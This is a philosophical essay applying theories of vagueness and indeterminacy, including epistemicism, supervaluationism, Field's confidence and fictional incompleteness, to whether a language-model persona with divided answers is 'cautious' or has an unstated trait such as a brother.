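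Which personas pass the boundary depends partly on the temperature. The rates in the line are for temperature 1. Assuming one-word answers, persona 321's rate falls from 68 per cent to below 65 once the temperature rises above about 1.22. If the boundary is instead 65 per cent at temperature 0.5, a persona that just reaches it says yes about 57.7 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Choosing temperature 0.5 rather than 1 therefore changes the verdict on about 73 personas, while moving the boundary from 65 to 66 per cent changes it for only ten.

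The wording of the question can change which persona ranks as more cautious. Suppose one persona answers yes 70 per cent of the time to one version and 58 per cent to another, while a second persona's rates are 64 and 66. Which is more cautious depends on how much each version counts. A persona may also answer yes at a different rate in a conversation about mountaineering than in one with no earlier messages. The way people use "cautious" would have to settle how much each version and each context counts.

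Whether a trait word applies also depends on the comparison class. MacFarlane points out that a BMW may be expensive without being expensive for a BMW. Likewise, a persona might be cautious for a person but not for an AI persona. This difficulty is less serious, because speakers can usually make clear which comparison they intend.

Different groups may also use the word differently. *Vagueness and Legal Theory* imagines two English towns, Towcester and Bicester, whose inhabitants use "thin" slightly differently. A borderline statement could then be true in one town's English and false in the other's. With personas, the two groups might be the engineers who build them and the public who chat with them.

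Some of these difficulties arise with people too. A woman may be careful with money and reckless on a bicycle, and no rule says how much each counts toward whether she is careful. Words also apply to things that no one had in mind when learning them, as "heap" applies to a heap of computer chips. An epistemicist can therefore say that use settles which temperatures and wordings count, in a way we cannot trace. This reply is consistent, but it requires use to settle several more questions exactly, including some that most speakers have never considered. On those questions, the persona seems to be a real case like the hypothetical animal between a cat and a dog, which existing use may not classify.

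The way people use trait words might fix a sharp boundary if future use is included. Jackman argues in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness* that the objection from use rests on "presentist" assumptions about how use and meaning are related. If later practice helps to determine what words mean now, conventions that people have yet to adopt could settle which conversations count. We would then be ignorant of the boundary partly because what fixes it has not happened yet.

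### Truths that nothing makes true

Roy Sorensen, the other leading epistemicist, accepts that nothing selects 65. He holds that borderline truths have no truthmaker, as Jago (2013) explains in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism*. A truthmaker is whatever in the world makes a statement true. For example, every inhabitant of India is a truthmaker for "There are people in India". On this view, "This persona is cautious" is true of one persona somewhere in the line and false of the next, but nothing makes it so.

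This is the arbitrary-fact reading applied to vague words. Williamson would reject its consequence that persona 321 could be cautious in one possible world and not in another, even if both worlds contained the same weights and the same habits of speech.

Sorensen argues for truths without truthmakers using the example of a card, which Weatherson (2003) describes in his *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"*. Each side of the card reads "The sentence on the other side of this card is false". If the two sentences have truth values, one is true and the other false. But anything that could make one true could equally make the other true, so the true one has no truthmaker. If borderline truths also lack truthmakers, and we can know only truths that have them, then nobody could know whether persona 321 is cautious. Beall, reviewing Sorensen's *Vagueness and Contradiction*, notes that Williamson's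 explanation is more limited, since it concerns what creatures with a particular kind of mind can know.

The card will not persuade someone who rejects bivalence, because they can say that neither sentence has a truth value. Weatherson questions why the view that vagueness consists in missing truthmakers is still a form of epistemicism, since on that view our ignorance is only a consequence of the vagueness.

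Jago's objection concerns the edges of the doubtful range. Suppose it is unclear whether a persona at 70 per cent is clearly cautious or a borderline case. Both possibilities should then be open. On Sorensen's view, the persona is clearly cautious if "This persona is cautious" has a truthmaker. If it has one, that truthmaker also makes true the statement that it exists, so its existence is clear. Jago argues further that the truthmaker could not exist without making "This persona is cautious" true, and that this necessary connection must be clear too. So if the persona is clearly cautious, it is clear that it is clearly cautious. Since we supposed that this was unclear, the persona is not clearly cautious, which rules out one of the two possibilities.

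Sorensen could avoid the problem by denying that the edges of the range are vague. Jago replies that the facts about physical things would then have gaps but the facts about which facts exist would not, and he sees no reason for this exception. In any case, Sorensen believes that the edges are vague. The objection therefore counts against his claim that borderline cases are the ones without truthmakers, although it does not show that every truth has a truthmaker.

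### A word with no single border

Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, keeps bivalence but gives up the single boundary. He pictures wallpaper that fades from black to white but is printed only in black and white dots. The dots are mixed together in the grey middle, so there is no single place where black stops. Watson thinks the cases to which a vague word applies are scattered in the same way, because people use the word erratically in doubtful cases. On this view, persona 321 might be cautious, 322 not cautious, and 323 cautious again.

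Watson's scatter concerns which personas the word "cautious" is true of, and it could exist even if every persona gave the same answer each time. The split in a persona's answers is different, because it comes from a program sampling them.

Watson explains what makes a borderline statement true by imagining an ideal jury of competent speakers who know all the relevant facts. If they agree that the statement is false, it is false; otherwise it is true. This reverses Williamson's default, so if a jury divided equally over persona 321, Watson would count the persona as cautious and Williamson would not. Both defaults preserve bivalence, so bivalence is no reason to prefer either.

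Wright gives a reason to reject the scattered picture, at least for words that depend on a single quantity. Anyone taller than a tall person must also be tall. In the simplified example, a persona that says yes more often than a cautious one should likewise be cautious. Watson keeps this principle for clear cases but drops it for borderline ones. He points out that real words depend on several things. Whether a man is bald, for example, depends on how his hair is arranged as well as on how much he has. But this shows only that the number of hairs is the wrong measure. It does not show that if two men differed only in how much hair they had, the hairier one could be bald and the other not.

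Erratic use of a trait word also may not make the word true of a scattered set of personas. If each of 1,000 speakers independently has a 60 per cent chance of calling a persona cautious, the number who do so will usually be between 570 and 630. The individual verdicts are unpredictable, but together they form a regular pattern. Watson needs a reason to think that the truth depends on the irregular individual verdicts rather than on this pattern.

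### Could machines find the boundary?

The philosophers Kerr and Scharp think Williamson was too quick to treat our ignorance as permanent. Companies now record enormous amounts of what people say, and machine learning can find patterns in it. Kerr and Scharp add that linguists already know which patterns matter to meaning. Theories of meaning have to explain speakers' judgements about which sentences follow from others, contradict them or mean the same thing. Those judgements would not change if a few people changed their minds about a borderline case, so Kerr and Scharp think meanings are less sensitive to small changes in use than Williamson believes.

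Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. Someone points a phone at a wall and asks whether the wall is mauve, and the app replies that it is lavender. The app might run on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. "Technological epistemicism" is the claim that people, or intelligent beings like them, will eventually remove all uncertainty about where words apply. Kerr and Scharp suspect instead that technology will remove only some vagueness, because in other cases the way people use a word, or the world itself, leaves open whether the word applies.

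The proposal would give us something like the record of use that Wright's ideal investigator needed, but it is less clear that the linguists' evidence could locate a boundary. For example, if someone buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight, it follows that he buttered it in the kitchen, and a theory of meaning should explain why. Speakers will also agree that nobody is cautious and reckless in the same respect at once. Both judgements are compatible with a boundary at either 65 or 66 per cent. Kerr and Scharp reply that formal theories assign exact ranges of application to words. But these theories often leave context to supply the threshold, which, as MacFarlane remarks, they can do on paper just by writing a small "c".

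Their example from real technology is a program that learns from botanists' labels and identifies a plant as an orchid. They say a botanist who refused to call the plant an orchid would be mistaken. That is plausible, because orchids are a biological group. Williamson already makes an exception where natural divisions keep a word's meaning steady, but they may not do so for "cautious".

A classifier for "cautious" would be trained on people's verdicts about personas. It might give persona 321 a score of 0.58, and its designers would have to choose the score at which it labels a persona "cautious". If they chose 0.5, the classifier would at best predict what most people would say, and Williamson denies that the majority's line must be the true one. To treat that line as the boundary, we would need a theory of how use determines meaning, which is what the objectors asked for.

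### Stipulating a cut-off

Researchers who need a boundary can also choose one. For example, Li and colleagues' test of a model's self-image produces a score, the sum of squared shares over ten sessions. To sort personas into stable and unstable, researchers have to choose a cut-off for this score, such as 0.6.

When a question has two possible answers, a split of eight to two scores 0.68 and one of seven to three scores 0.58. A persona whose underlying probabilities of giving each answer are 68 and 32 per cent would reach the 0.6 cut-off in about a third of ten-session tests, but almost never in tests of 1,000 sessions. A laboratory that wants the label to depend on the persona rather than the length of the test must therefore apply the cut-off to the underlying probabilities. This persona then scores 0.56 and counts as unstable on that question.

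Like any stipulated cut-off, 0.6 gives "stable" a new sense, because precise words are not synonymous with vague ones, as *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* points out. Still, *Vagueness and Legal Theory* notes that, on Williamson's theory, a precise definition of "thin" would change what the word means but might not change whom it applies to. Likewise, the 0.6 cut-off could coincide with the old boundary, though only by luck, since 0.65 might fit the clear cases equally well.

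A cut-off can be reasonable without being a discovery. *Vagueness and Legal Theory* gives the example of a by-law that requires cyclists to use lights "after dark". A magistrate might sensibly apply the exact times when other laws require lights on cars. Cyclists would then know when to switch on their lights, but the magistrate would not have discovered when darkness falls.

Even a stipulation can leave cases open. *Vagueness, Response-Dependence and Rule-Following* (2005) discusses Williamson's invented word "dommal", which applies to dogs and does not apply to non-mammals. This definition doesn't settle whether a cat is a dommal. The scoring rule also leaves cases open until we decide which answers count as the same. If a persona names its favourite flower as "rose" five times and "wild rose" five times, it scores 1 if these count as one answer and 0.5 if they count as two.

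If researchers and then the public adopted the 0.6 rule, it might come to define "stable" for personas. On the usual view, that would leave the old question unanswered. But if Jackman is right that the objection wrongly ignores how people use a word at other times, the new convention might help determine what people had meant all along.

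## What would it be for a persona's trait to be genuinely indeterminate?

An epistemicist holds that "cautious" has a boundary, even if she cannot say what puts it at 65 per cent rather than 66. One could conclude instead that speakers have left open whether many of the personas in the line are cautious. On this indeterminacy reading, an engineer may know that a persona answers yes 68 per cent of the time and be unable to say whether it is cautious, but she is not ignorant of anything, because there is no further fact to know.

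Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) worked this idea out in detail. Fine calls vagueness a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word that, like "dommal", has an incomplete definition. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15, and not nice if it is less than 13. Speakers could extend the definition to make 14 nice or not nice without retracting any part of it.

### Truth on every acceptable cut-off

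Fine's theory, supervaluationism, defines truth for vague sentences in terms of these possible extensions. A sharpening is a way of making a word completely precise, and it is admissible if it respects the settled cases. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others.

Suppose that "cautious" has no actual cut-off, and that speakers could put one at any persona's rate from 50 to 90 per cent in the line of 1,001 personas without misusing the word. This range is wider than the epistemicist's range of 60 to 70 per cent, which contained only cut-offs close to the actual one. Since the rates are 0.1 points apart, there are 401 permissible cut-offs, or sharpenings. The persona at 68 per cent is cautious on the 181 sharpenings with cut-offs from 50 to 68 per cent, and not cautious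 on the other 220.

| Statement | Sharpenings on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The persona at 68% is cautious | 181 | Neither true nor false |
| The persona at 68% is cautious or it is not | 401 | True |
| The persona at 68% is cautious and it is not | 0 | False |
| If the persona at 60% is cautious, so is the one at 68% | 401 | True |
| Some persona in the line is cautious and the next one is not | 401 | True |

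The persona's divided answers do not by themselves make the claim indeterminate. If the admissible cut-offs ran only from 70 to 90 per cent, the persona would still say yes 68 times in 100, but it would definitely not be cautious.

A simpler theory would add a third value, "indefinite", to the truth tables of ordinary logic. Fine shows why this fails, using a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other, but "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, because it only repeats an indefinite claim. A truth table must give both conjunctions the same value, because their parts have the same values. Likewise, a persona may be a borderline case of both "cautious" and "reckless", but "it is cautious and reckless" is still false.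 Sharpenings give the right result because a cut-off that makes the persona cautious also stops it from being reckless.

The last line in the table is the strangest. Every sharpening makes some persona the last cautious one, so it is true that there is a last cautious persona. But different sharpenings pick different personas, so it is not true of any particular persona that it is the last. This is how Fine answers the sorites paradox. The premise that each cautious persona is followed by another cautious one is false, although nobody can name a persona for which it fails.

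He makes this easier to accept by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish, and someone says, "John went to the bank or he did not." The sentence is true whichever kind of bank the speaker means. But "John went to the bank" is true on one meaning and false on the other, and so is its denial. In the same way, "the persona is cautious or it is not" can be true even if neither half is true.

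### What happens to truth

Williamson objects that this conflicts with how we normally use the word "true". We move freely between "the persona is cautious" and "it is true that the persona is cautious". If we may always do so, calling a sentence neither true nor false leads to the contradiction in his argument for bivalence. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, finds this argument completely convincing, although he rejects epistemicism.

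Fine can reply by distinguishing two notions of truth. Plain truth lets us move freely between a sentence and the claim that it is true, so it is exactly as vague as the sentence we apply it to. Truth in his theory is definite truth, which means plain truth on every sharpening. The gap between truth and falsity concerns only definite truth. If the persona is not definitely cautious, it does not follow that it is not cautious. Dorr would stop equating truth with truth on every sharpening, because he thinks doing so causes trouble and explains nothing. He can then say that the claim that the persona is cautious is true or false, and that it is indeterminate which.

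Both replies depend on the word "definitely". Epistemicists take it to mean "knowably", but supervaluationists cannot, so they need another meaning. Hartry Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, argues that they cannot use sharpenings to define it. If "definitely cautious" means "cautious on every admissible sharpening", we have to say which sharpenings are admissible. If only the correct one is, nothing is indeterminate, and if all are except the definitely incorrect ones, the definition is circular. Field does not think this is fatal, because we understand "not" perfectly well without being able to define it in simpler terms. But he thinks supervaluationists must explain how regarding a question as having no definite answer affects someone's thinking.

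### Sharp edges at 50 and 90 per cent

Williamson also objects that supervaluationism, like other rivals of epistemicism, has hidden boundaries of its own. The example has two, one of which separates the persona at 90 per cent, which is definitely cautious, from the one at 89.9, which is borderline.

Supervaluationists answer that "admissible" is vague too. Suppose the highest admissible cut-off could be anywhere from 88 to 92 per cent. The persona at 90 is definitely cautious if the limit is 89 and borderline if it is 91, so it is unsettled whether the persona is a borderline case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Fine represents it with sets of sharpenings, sets of those sets, and so on, which allows a persona to be definitely cautious without being definitely definitely cautious.

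This moves the sharp edges without removing them. The cutoffs at 88 and 92 are now exact, and making them vague creates new edges one level up. Fine admits that there is no natural place to stop. If the levels end somewhere, a precise boundary separates the personas that are cautious on every sharpening from all the others. If they don't, he says, what our language means would be an intrinsically vague fact. Even an endless series of levels may not remove the edges. Field reports Williamson's point that we can combine all the levels into one by calling a persona "super-definitely" cautious if it is definitely cautious, definitely definitely cautious, and so on forever. By classical logic, the line of personas contains a last one that is super-definitely cautious.

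Even so, the objection does not show that "cautious" has a boundary at 65 per cent. A supervaluationist could accept that there is an unknowable boundary between the cases speakers have settled and those they have not, and still hold that speakers have not settled whether the persona at 68 per cent is cautious.

### Could the indeterminacy be in the persona?

Supervaluationism attributes indeterminacy to imprecise words. Some philosophers think that the world itself can be unsettled, in which case making our words precise would not remove the indeterminacy. Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, define a claim as metaphysically indeterminate if it is indefinite and the source of the indefiniteness is the world apart from our ways of representing it. They treat this indeterminacy as basic rather than explaining it in simpler terms, as some philosophers treat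 the difference between past and present. In their model there are several completely precise ways for the world to be, and it is unsettled which is actual. Eklund (2011), in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled*, notes that their theory is fully classical and keeps bivalence.

Barnes and Williams also mention a rough test, in which we imagine making every representation precise and see whether any indefiniteness remains beyond mere ignorance. We can easily apply it to "cautious" by stipulating that the word means answering yes at least 70 per cent of the time to one fixed question, in an empty conversation, at temperature 1. The persona at 68 per cent is then not cautious, and nothing remains indefinite. The persona's name may also be vague, but we can stipulate what it refers to as well.

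A language model's weights are exact, and so is every answer distribution they determine. Rounding on a busy server changes which numbers the machine computes, but those numbers are also exact. *Modelling deep indeterminacy* discusses a different case, a kind of indeterminacy that arguably arises in quantum mechanics from the Kochen–Specker theorem. Roughly, for certain systems, no assignment of definite values to all the measurable quantities at once respects the relations between those quantities. The paper argues that models like that of Barnes and Williams, which use completely precise worlds, cannot accommodate this. A language model has no indeterminacy of this kind, because it has a definite probability of answering yes in every context, and all these probabilities are consistent with one another.

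However, exact weights do not by themselves rule out indeterminacy about the persona. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, by Barnes's co-author Williams (2014), borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha enters a machine that rearranges him so drastically that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out is still Alpha. Alpha may know exactly where every particle will be and still not be able to say whether he will survive. Likewise, if the persona is something over and above the distribution, as a person might be over and above his particles, a fact about it could be unsettled. But someone who believes this has to say what the extra thing is, because otherwise the indeterminacy could equally lie in our words "survive" and "cautious".

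Jessica Wilson's account is easier to combine with exact weights. In *Indeterminacy in the World*, she starts from the relation between a general property, such as being red, and a more specific version of it, such as being scarlet. Something red is normally also a particular shade of red. Wilson thinks indeterminacy occurs when something has the general property but no single specific version of it, either because it has none or because it has several. Barnes and Williams hold that it is unsettled which precise state of affairs obtains, whereas Wilson holds that an imprecise state of affairs definitely obtains. A persona might have an attitude to risk without having any particular one, or it might have two, such as being tolerant of risk in conversations about whitewater rafting and averse to it in conversations about lotteries.

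The weights could determine exactly that. But the persona in the example may have a specific attitude. A tendency to choose safety 68 per cent of the time is specific, even if English has no word for it.

### The distribution as the whole fact

According to the distribution reading, that tendency is all there is to find. It is like the bias of a bent coin that lands heads 68 per cent of the time. The bias is a definite property, and when we know it, we know everything about how the coin tends to land. Nobody thinks that the coin is secretly a heads coin, or that it is indeterminate whether it is one. Philosophers of vagueness have had little reason to consider a view like this, because their usual examples, such as whether a pile of sand is a heap or a man is bald, don't involve behaviour that varies across repeated trials.

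A persona's bias has many parts. A complete description would list the probability of every reply in every possible context and setting. The weights determine the whole list, so nothing in it is indeterminate. On the distribution reading, if two personas had the same list, one could not be cautious while the other was not.

The distribution reading is attractive as an account of what the persona is disposed to say. But it leaves open when to call a persona "cautious", because the word either applies or does not, while the rate can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A defender of the reading could stop using the word and report only rates and comparisons, such as that a persona at 68 per cent is more cautious than one at 60. If they keep the word, they have to say which distributions count as cautious. Epistemicists will reply that this question has an exact answer, and supervaluationists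 will deny it. The distribution reading is therefore a rival to their views only if its defender gives up yes-or-no answers about whether a persona is cautious.

Words such as "prefers" are harder to replace, because we use them to explain what people do. If someone prefers safety, we expect her to choose the safer of two investments as well as to say that she likes safety. A persona may say yes 68 per cent of the time when asked whether it prefers safety, yet choose the risky option whenever it actually has to act. Adding its choices to the list gives us the relevant facts, but doesn't tell us which pattern in them amounts to a preference. A defender of the distribution reading can fairly reply that we face the same problem with people, but this means that the list alone is not enough to establish what the persona prefers.

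"Believes" raises a further difficulty, because beliefs can be right or wrong. Suppose a persona says in 68 conversations that it will rain tomorrow and in 32 that it will not. If it rains, 68 of the replies were right and 32 were wrong, but the distribution was neither. It could be well or badly calibrated, as a forecaster's probabilities are, but only if we treat 68 per cent as the persona's degree of belief. As the example of the persona that always answers "probably" showed, the spread of answers and the degree of belief may be different quantities. Consistency is also a problem. Someone who tells one friend that it will rain and another that it won't has contradicted himself or changed his mind. If the distribution is the whole fact, the persona has done neither, and we need a reason to call what it has a belief.

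### How confident should we be that the persona is cautious?

The sharp-boundary and indeterminacy readings justify different degrees of confidence. Suppose an epistemicist knows that the persona's rate is exactly 68 per cent. She thinks that one cut-off for caution is correct, and she regards each of the 401 candidates from 50 to 90 per cent, spaced 0.1 percentage points apart, as equally likely. Since 181 of them are at or below 68 per cent, her confidence that the persona is cautious is 181/401, or about 0.45, and her confidence that it is not is about 0.55. The two sum to 1, as they would for any other unknown fact.

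Field thinks this mistakes the kind of question it is. He compares it with a question about the inside of a black hole, which may have an answer that nobody can ever discover. It is reasonable to wonder about that, but he thinks it misguided to wonder whether someone is rich once we know all about his money and know that he is a borderline case. His account of confidence captures the difference. Write A for a claim and D for "definitely". A person's confidence in A is

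Q(A) = P(DA),

where P is an ordinary probability function that Field uses only to construct Q. So confidence in A is the probability that A is definitely the case. It follows that

Q(A) + Q(not A) = 1 − P(A is borderline).

On Field's account, if we know that the persona is a borderline case, our confidence that it is cautious should be 0, and so should our confidence that it is not. But "it is cautious or it is not" is definitely true, so our confidence in that should be 1. These degrees of belief therefore do not follow the ordinary rule that, when A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. They satisfy the weaker rule that confidence in "A or B" must be at least that sum.

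Often we are unsure whether a case is borderline. Suppose a user thinks at first that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, then hears nine yeses in ten conversations. The probability that the rate is above 90 per cent is now about 0.30, and the probability that it is below 50 per cent is less than 0.01. That leaves a probability of about 0.69 that the persona is borderline. On Field's account, the user should be about 0.30 confident that the persona is cautious and about 0.01 confident that it is not. An epistemicist with the same evidence, and no idea where between 50 and 90 per cent the cut-off lies, would be about 0.80 confident that the persona is cautious and 0.20 confident that it is not.

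### A bet on whether the persona is cautious

We can turn these degrees of confidence into prices. A ticket pays £100 if the persona is cautious, as judged by an all-knowing referee. Field mentions bets only in passing, so to apply his account here we must also assume that a buyer will pay at most her confidence multiplied by the prize.

| Ticket pays £100 if the persona is... | Price if the two confidences must sum to 1 | Highest price if they may sum to less |
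|---|---|---|
| cautious (known rate 68%) | £45 | £0 |
| not cautious (known rate 68%) | £55 | £0 |
| cautious or not cautious (known rate 68%) | £100 | £100 |
| cautious (nine yeses in ten) | £80 | £30 |
| not cautious (nine yeses in ten) | £20 | £1 |

The second and third columns differ most when we know the most about the persona. Once the rate is known, someone who follows Field will pay £100 for a ticket that covers both outcomes but nothing for a ticket that covers only one of them.

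This looks exploitable. If she owns both single tickets and thinks each is worth nothing, a dealer can buy them from her for £1 each and collect £100 from the referee. She can avoid this by setting different buying and selling prices. To sell a ticket on "cautious", she should ask for £100 multiplied by one minus her confidence that the persona is not cautious, which comes to £100 when the rate is known. She then won't trade at any price between the two, and the dealer gets nothing. After nine yeses in ten, she would buy the "cautious" ticket for up to £30 and sell it for no less than about £99.

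If the ticket pays only when the persona is *definitely* cautious, both single tickets can lose, and the prices in the last column are ordinary probabilities. An epistemicist who reads "definitely" as "knowably" could accept those prices if she drew the borderline range in the same place. The two sides therefore disagree about bets on whether the persona is cautious, but need not disagree about bets on whether it is definitely cautious.

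### Choosing at random

Williams gives different advice. In his example, Alpha cares only about himself, and before he enters the Cabinet a broker offers him an investment that will make Omega rich. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100 units to Alpha and refusing is worth 10. If Omega is someone else, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90, because refusing at least leaves Alpha money to spend on a party. If there were a 50 per cent chance that Omega was Alpha, the average would be 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so Alpha could decide to invest. But if it is indeterminate whether they are the same person, he has no such probability to use.

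Williams considers a rule on which Alpha may do whatever is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. Williams then adds that Alpha should choose at random, taking each action with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. For the £100 ticket and the persona at 68 per cent, this means buying with a probability of about 45 per cent. That probability is the same at any price between £0 and £100, because buying is best on exactly the sharpenings where the persona is cautious. An epistemicist would always buy at £30 and never at £90, but someone who follows Williams would buy about 45 per cent of the time at either price, which is hard to accept.

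Choosing at random each time can also lose the buyer money whatever the truth about the persona. Suppose a dealer offers her the ticket for £30 and, if she buys it, offers to buy it back for £15. If she chooses at random both times, she has about a 25 per cent chance of buying the ticket and then selling it back, which loses her £15. Williams avoids this by making later choices depend on earlier ones. Once the buyer has bought the ticket, she sets aside the sharpenings on which buying was a mistake. The persona is cautious on all those that remain, so she keeps the ticket.

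The philosopher Adam Elga found a further problem. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a sum worth one unit to decide five minutes later, when Alpha expects to choose at random between investing and refusing, with equal chances. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 56, less than the 100 he gets by investing now. If he is not, waiting is worth −94, less than the −90 he gets by refusing now. Waiting is therefore not best on either sharpening, so the rule forbids him to take free money. Williams agrees that this is bad advice. Alpha could avoid the problem by deciding now what he will do in five minutes, but Williams admits that real people cannot plan for every complication.

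The same rule works better when applied to what people say. Someone who must call a borderline patch of colour red or not red should say "red" with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is red. Williams imagines 99 borderline patches running from red towards orange, with 100 possible places for the boundary. If we show someone only the 91st patch, she will call it red 9 per cent of the time. If she has already called the first 90 patches red, only ten boundaries remain, and the 91st is red on nine of them, so she will call it red 90 per cent of the time. This explains why people feel pressure to keep saying "red", although Williams notes that real speakers sometimes change their earlier answers.

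A persona that answered this way would vary its answers between conversations but stay consistent within each one. If it counted as cautious on 68 per cent of sharpenings, saying yes in 68 per cent of conversations could be a reasonable way to talk about an indeterminate trait. But that split does not show that the model is doing this, because a model that had merely learned from text in which 68 per cent of speakers said yes could produce the same split without representing any sharpenings.

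### Dorr on saying neither yes nor no

Dorr thinks that vagueness requires neither ignorance nor a special kind of confidence. He asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". We don't want to say yes or no, and someone who knew everything about the glass would be just as reluctant, he thinks, because either answer would mislead.

To show how this could come about, Dorr describes two creatures that look for fruit trees in a jungle. When one finds a tree, it hoots or yelps. A hoot makes the other expect more fruit and a yelp makes it expect less, but neither sound corresponds to an exact number. If the listener can see that its partner has found a tree, the finder will stay silent when there is a middling amount of fruit, because either sound would mislead. The finder knows how much fruit there is, so its silence doesn't come from ignorance. Dorr adds in a note that the creatures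 could have ordinary degrees of belief, so vagueness does not require the kind that Field describes.

Suppose a customer asks the engineer whether the persona at 68 per cent is cautious. "Yes" would suggest a higher rate, "no" a lower one, and "I don't know" that she had not measured it. Her best reply is that the persona chooses safety about two-thirds of the time. "I don't know" would have been the right answer if the customer had asked whether the rate was above 65 per cent and she had seen only ten conversations.

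Dorr also accepts that the persona is cautious or not cautious. He suggests that we avoid saying so because it invites the question "Which?", and we have no straightforward answer. We don't have this reluctance when we really are ignorant. For example, a scientist who finds that an alien's eyes are sensitive to long wavelengths of light can say that its sun must be red or orange, because if someone asks which, she can say that she doesn't know.

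Dorr would say that it is indeterminate whether the engineer knows that the persona is cautious. Suppose instead that she knows neither that it is cautious nor that it is not, but is not ignorant of any fact about it. If it were cautious, there would be a fact that she did not know, so it is not cautious. By the same reasoning, it is cautious, which is a contradiction. To escape it, Dorr gives up the assumption that nobody can know the answer to an indeterminate question, which is a premise of the argument for ignorance that he set out in discussing Williamson.

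Many philosophers find this implausible, because they think they can tell by introspection that they have no belief either way about a borderline case. Dorr replies that if asked whether he *thinks* the glass is pretty full, he would hedge just as he does about the glass itself, with an answer like "I do and I don't".

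## Is there a fact about details the persona has never been asked for?

A persona's answers may be as divided on a plain question like "Do you have a brother?" as they are on its caution, even though "I do and I don't" would be a strange reply. Suppose a company offers a companion persona called Nora, and its instructions to the model describe her as a retired ship's cook who grew up in Hull. The instructions don't mention siblings, and no user has asked about them. If users did ask, in 100 new conversations, Nora would say in about 68 that she has a brother and in about 32 that she doesn't, which raises the question of whether she has one.

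The vagueness of words is not the difficulty here. A closer comparison is with a detail that a novelist never wrote down.

### What a novel leaves open

Arthur Conan Doyle never says whether Sherlock Holmes has an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he first meets Dr Watson. The philosopher David Lewis raised the question in 1978 and thought it "absurd" to suppose that it has an answer. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, argue that it does have one, although nobody, including Doyle, could have known the answer.

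Both sides accept that a story has settled facts, which readers can in principle know. The text states some of them, such as that Holmes is a detective. Others, such as that Hamlet has two nostrils, follow obviously from what the author took for granted. A story may even have settled facts that its author could not have known, such as that a bacterium caused Katerina Ivanovna's tuberculosis in *Crime and Punishment*. According to *Inheriting the World*, the philosopher John Woods thinks stories inherit such facts because whatever is true in the world is true in a story unless the author says otherwise. But the real world contains no Holmes, so the story can't inherit a fact about how many hairs he has.

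Lewis's theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A claim is true in a story if it is true in every world that fits the settled facts. Holmes has an odd number of hairs in some of these worlds and an even number in others, so neither claim is true in the story. But he has one or the other in all of them, so it is true in the story that the number is odd or even. Supervaluationism has the same structure, with cut-offs in place of worlds. Lewis's theory implies that in Nora's story it is neither true that she has a brother nor true that she has none.

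Roy Sorensen, who holds that borderline truths have no truthmaker, proposed in *Fictional Incompleteness as Vagueness* (1991) that the gaps in a story are a kind of vagueness. If he is right, and epistemicism is the right theory of vagueness, then Holmes has a definite number of hairs that we cannot know. Rossholm (2013), in *Bidrag till en fiktionologisk epistemologi*, is also suspicious of the idea that fictional worlds are incomplete, which he thinks usually confuses what exists with what we can know. He finds the idea more plausible for some works, such as Kafka's *The Trial*, but says that we could describe even these cases as vagueness.

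### The coin in the last episode of *JAG*

Blumberg and Holguín's main example is the American television series *JAG*. In the last episode, the two main characters, Mac and Harm, are engaged but have jobs in different countries. They agree that one of them will resign, and their friend Bud tosses a fair coin to decide which. Mac will give up her job if the result is heads, and Harm will give up his if it is tails. The episode ends with the coin in mid-air. Blumberg and Holguín assume that the writers never had any view about how it landed.

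A viewer who knows all this cannot properly say "I know whether the coin landed heads" or "I'm sure that it landed heads", but "I wonder whether it landed heads" and "I hope that it landed heads" sound fine. It also seems right to give heads a probability of 50 per cent. If the coin had been biased two to one towards heads, the viewer could say "I think that it landed heads". "I wish that it had landed heads" sounds wrong. Blumberg and Holguín's explanation is that we wish for something only when we are sure that it is not so, and the viewer isn't sure that the coin landed tails.

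Lewis's theory does not fit these judgments. If it were correct, anyone who knew how the episode ended would know that "the coin landed heads" is not true in the story. They should then give heads a probability of zero and would have nothing to wonder about.

Saying that the claim is neither true nor false does not help. "The king of France is happy" is often thought to lack a truth value, because France has no king. But "I wonder whether the king of France is happy" and "I know whether the king of France is happy" sound equally bad, whereas with the coin only the "I know" sentence sounds bad. The proposal would also allow someone to say truly, "I wonder whether the coin landed heads, but I don't wonder whether it is true that it did", which sounds absurd.

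### From wondering to a single world

Blumberg and Holguín next consider a short inference. Suppose a viewer knows neither that the result was heads nor that it was something else. It seems to follow that she doesn't know whether it was heads. On Lewis's theory this does not follow, because she could still know that heads is not true in the story. To make the inference valid, they adopt a principle about negation:

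(N) A claim is not true in a story if and only if its negation is true in the story.

If truth in the story is still truth in every world that represents it, (N) leaves room for only one such world:

1. Suppose that two worlds represent the story, and the coin lands heads in one and tails in the other.
2. Then "the coin landed heads" is not true in the story, because it is false in the second world.
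3. By (N), "the coin did not land heads" is true in the story.
4. But that claim is false in the first world, so it is not true in the story, which contradicts step 3.

The same reasoning applies to any two worlds that differ at all. So a single world must represent the story, and every precise question has an answer in that world. For any claim, either it or its negation is true in the story, a principle Blumberg and Holguín call fictional excluded middle.

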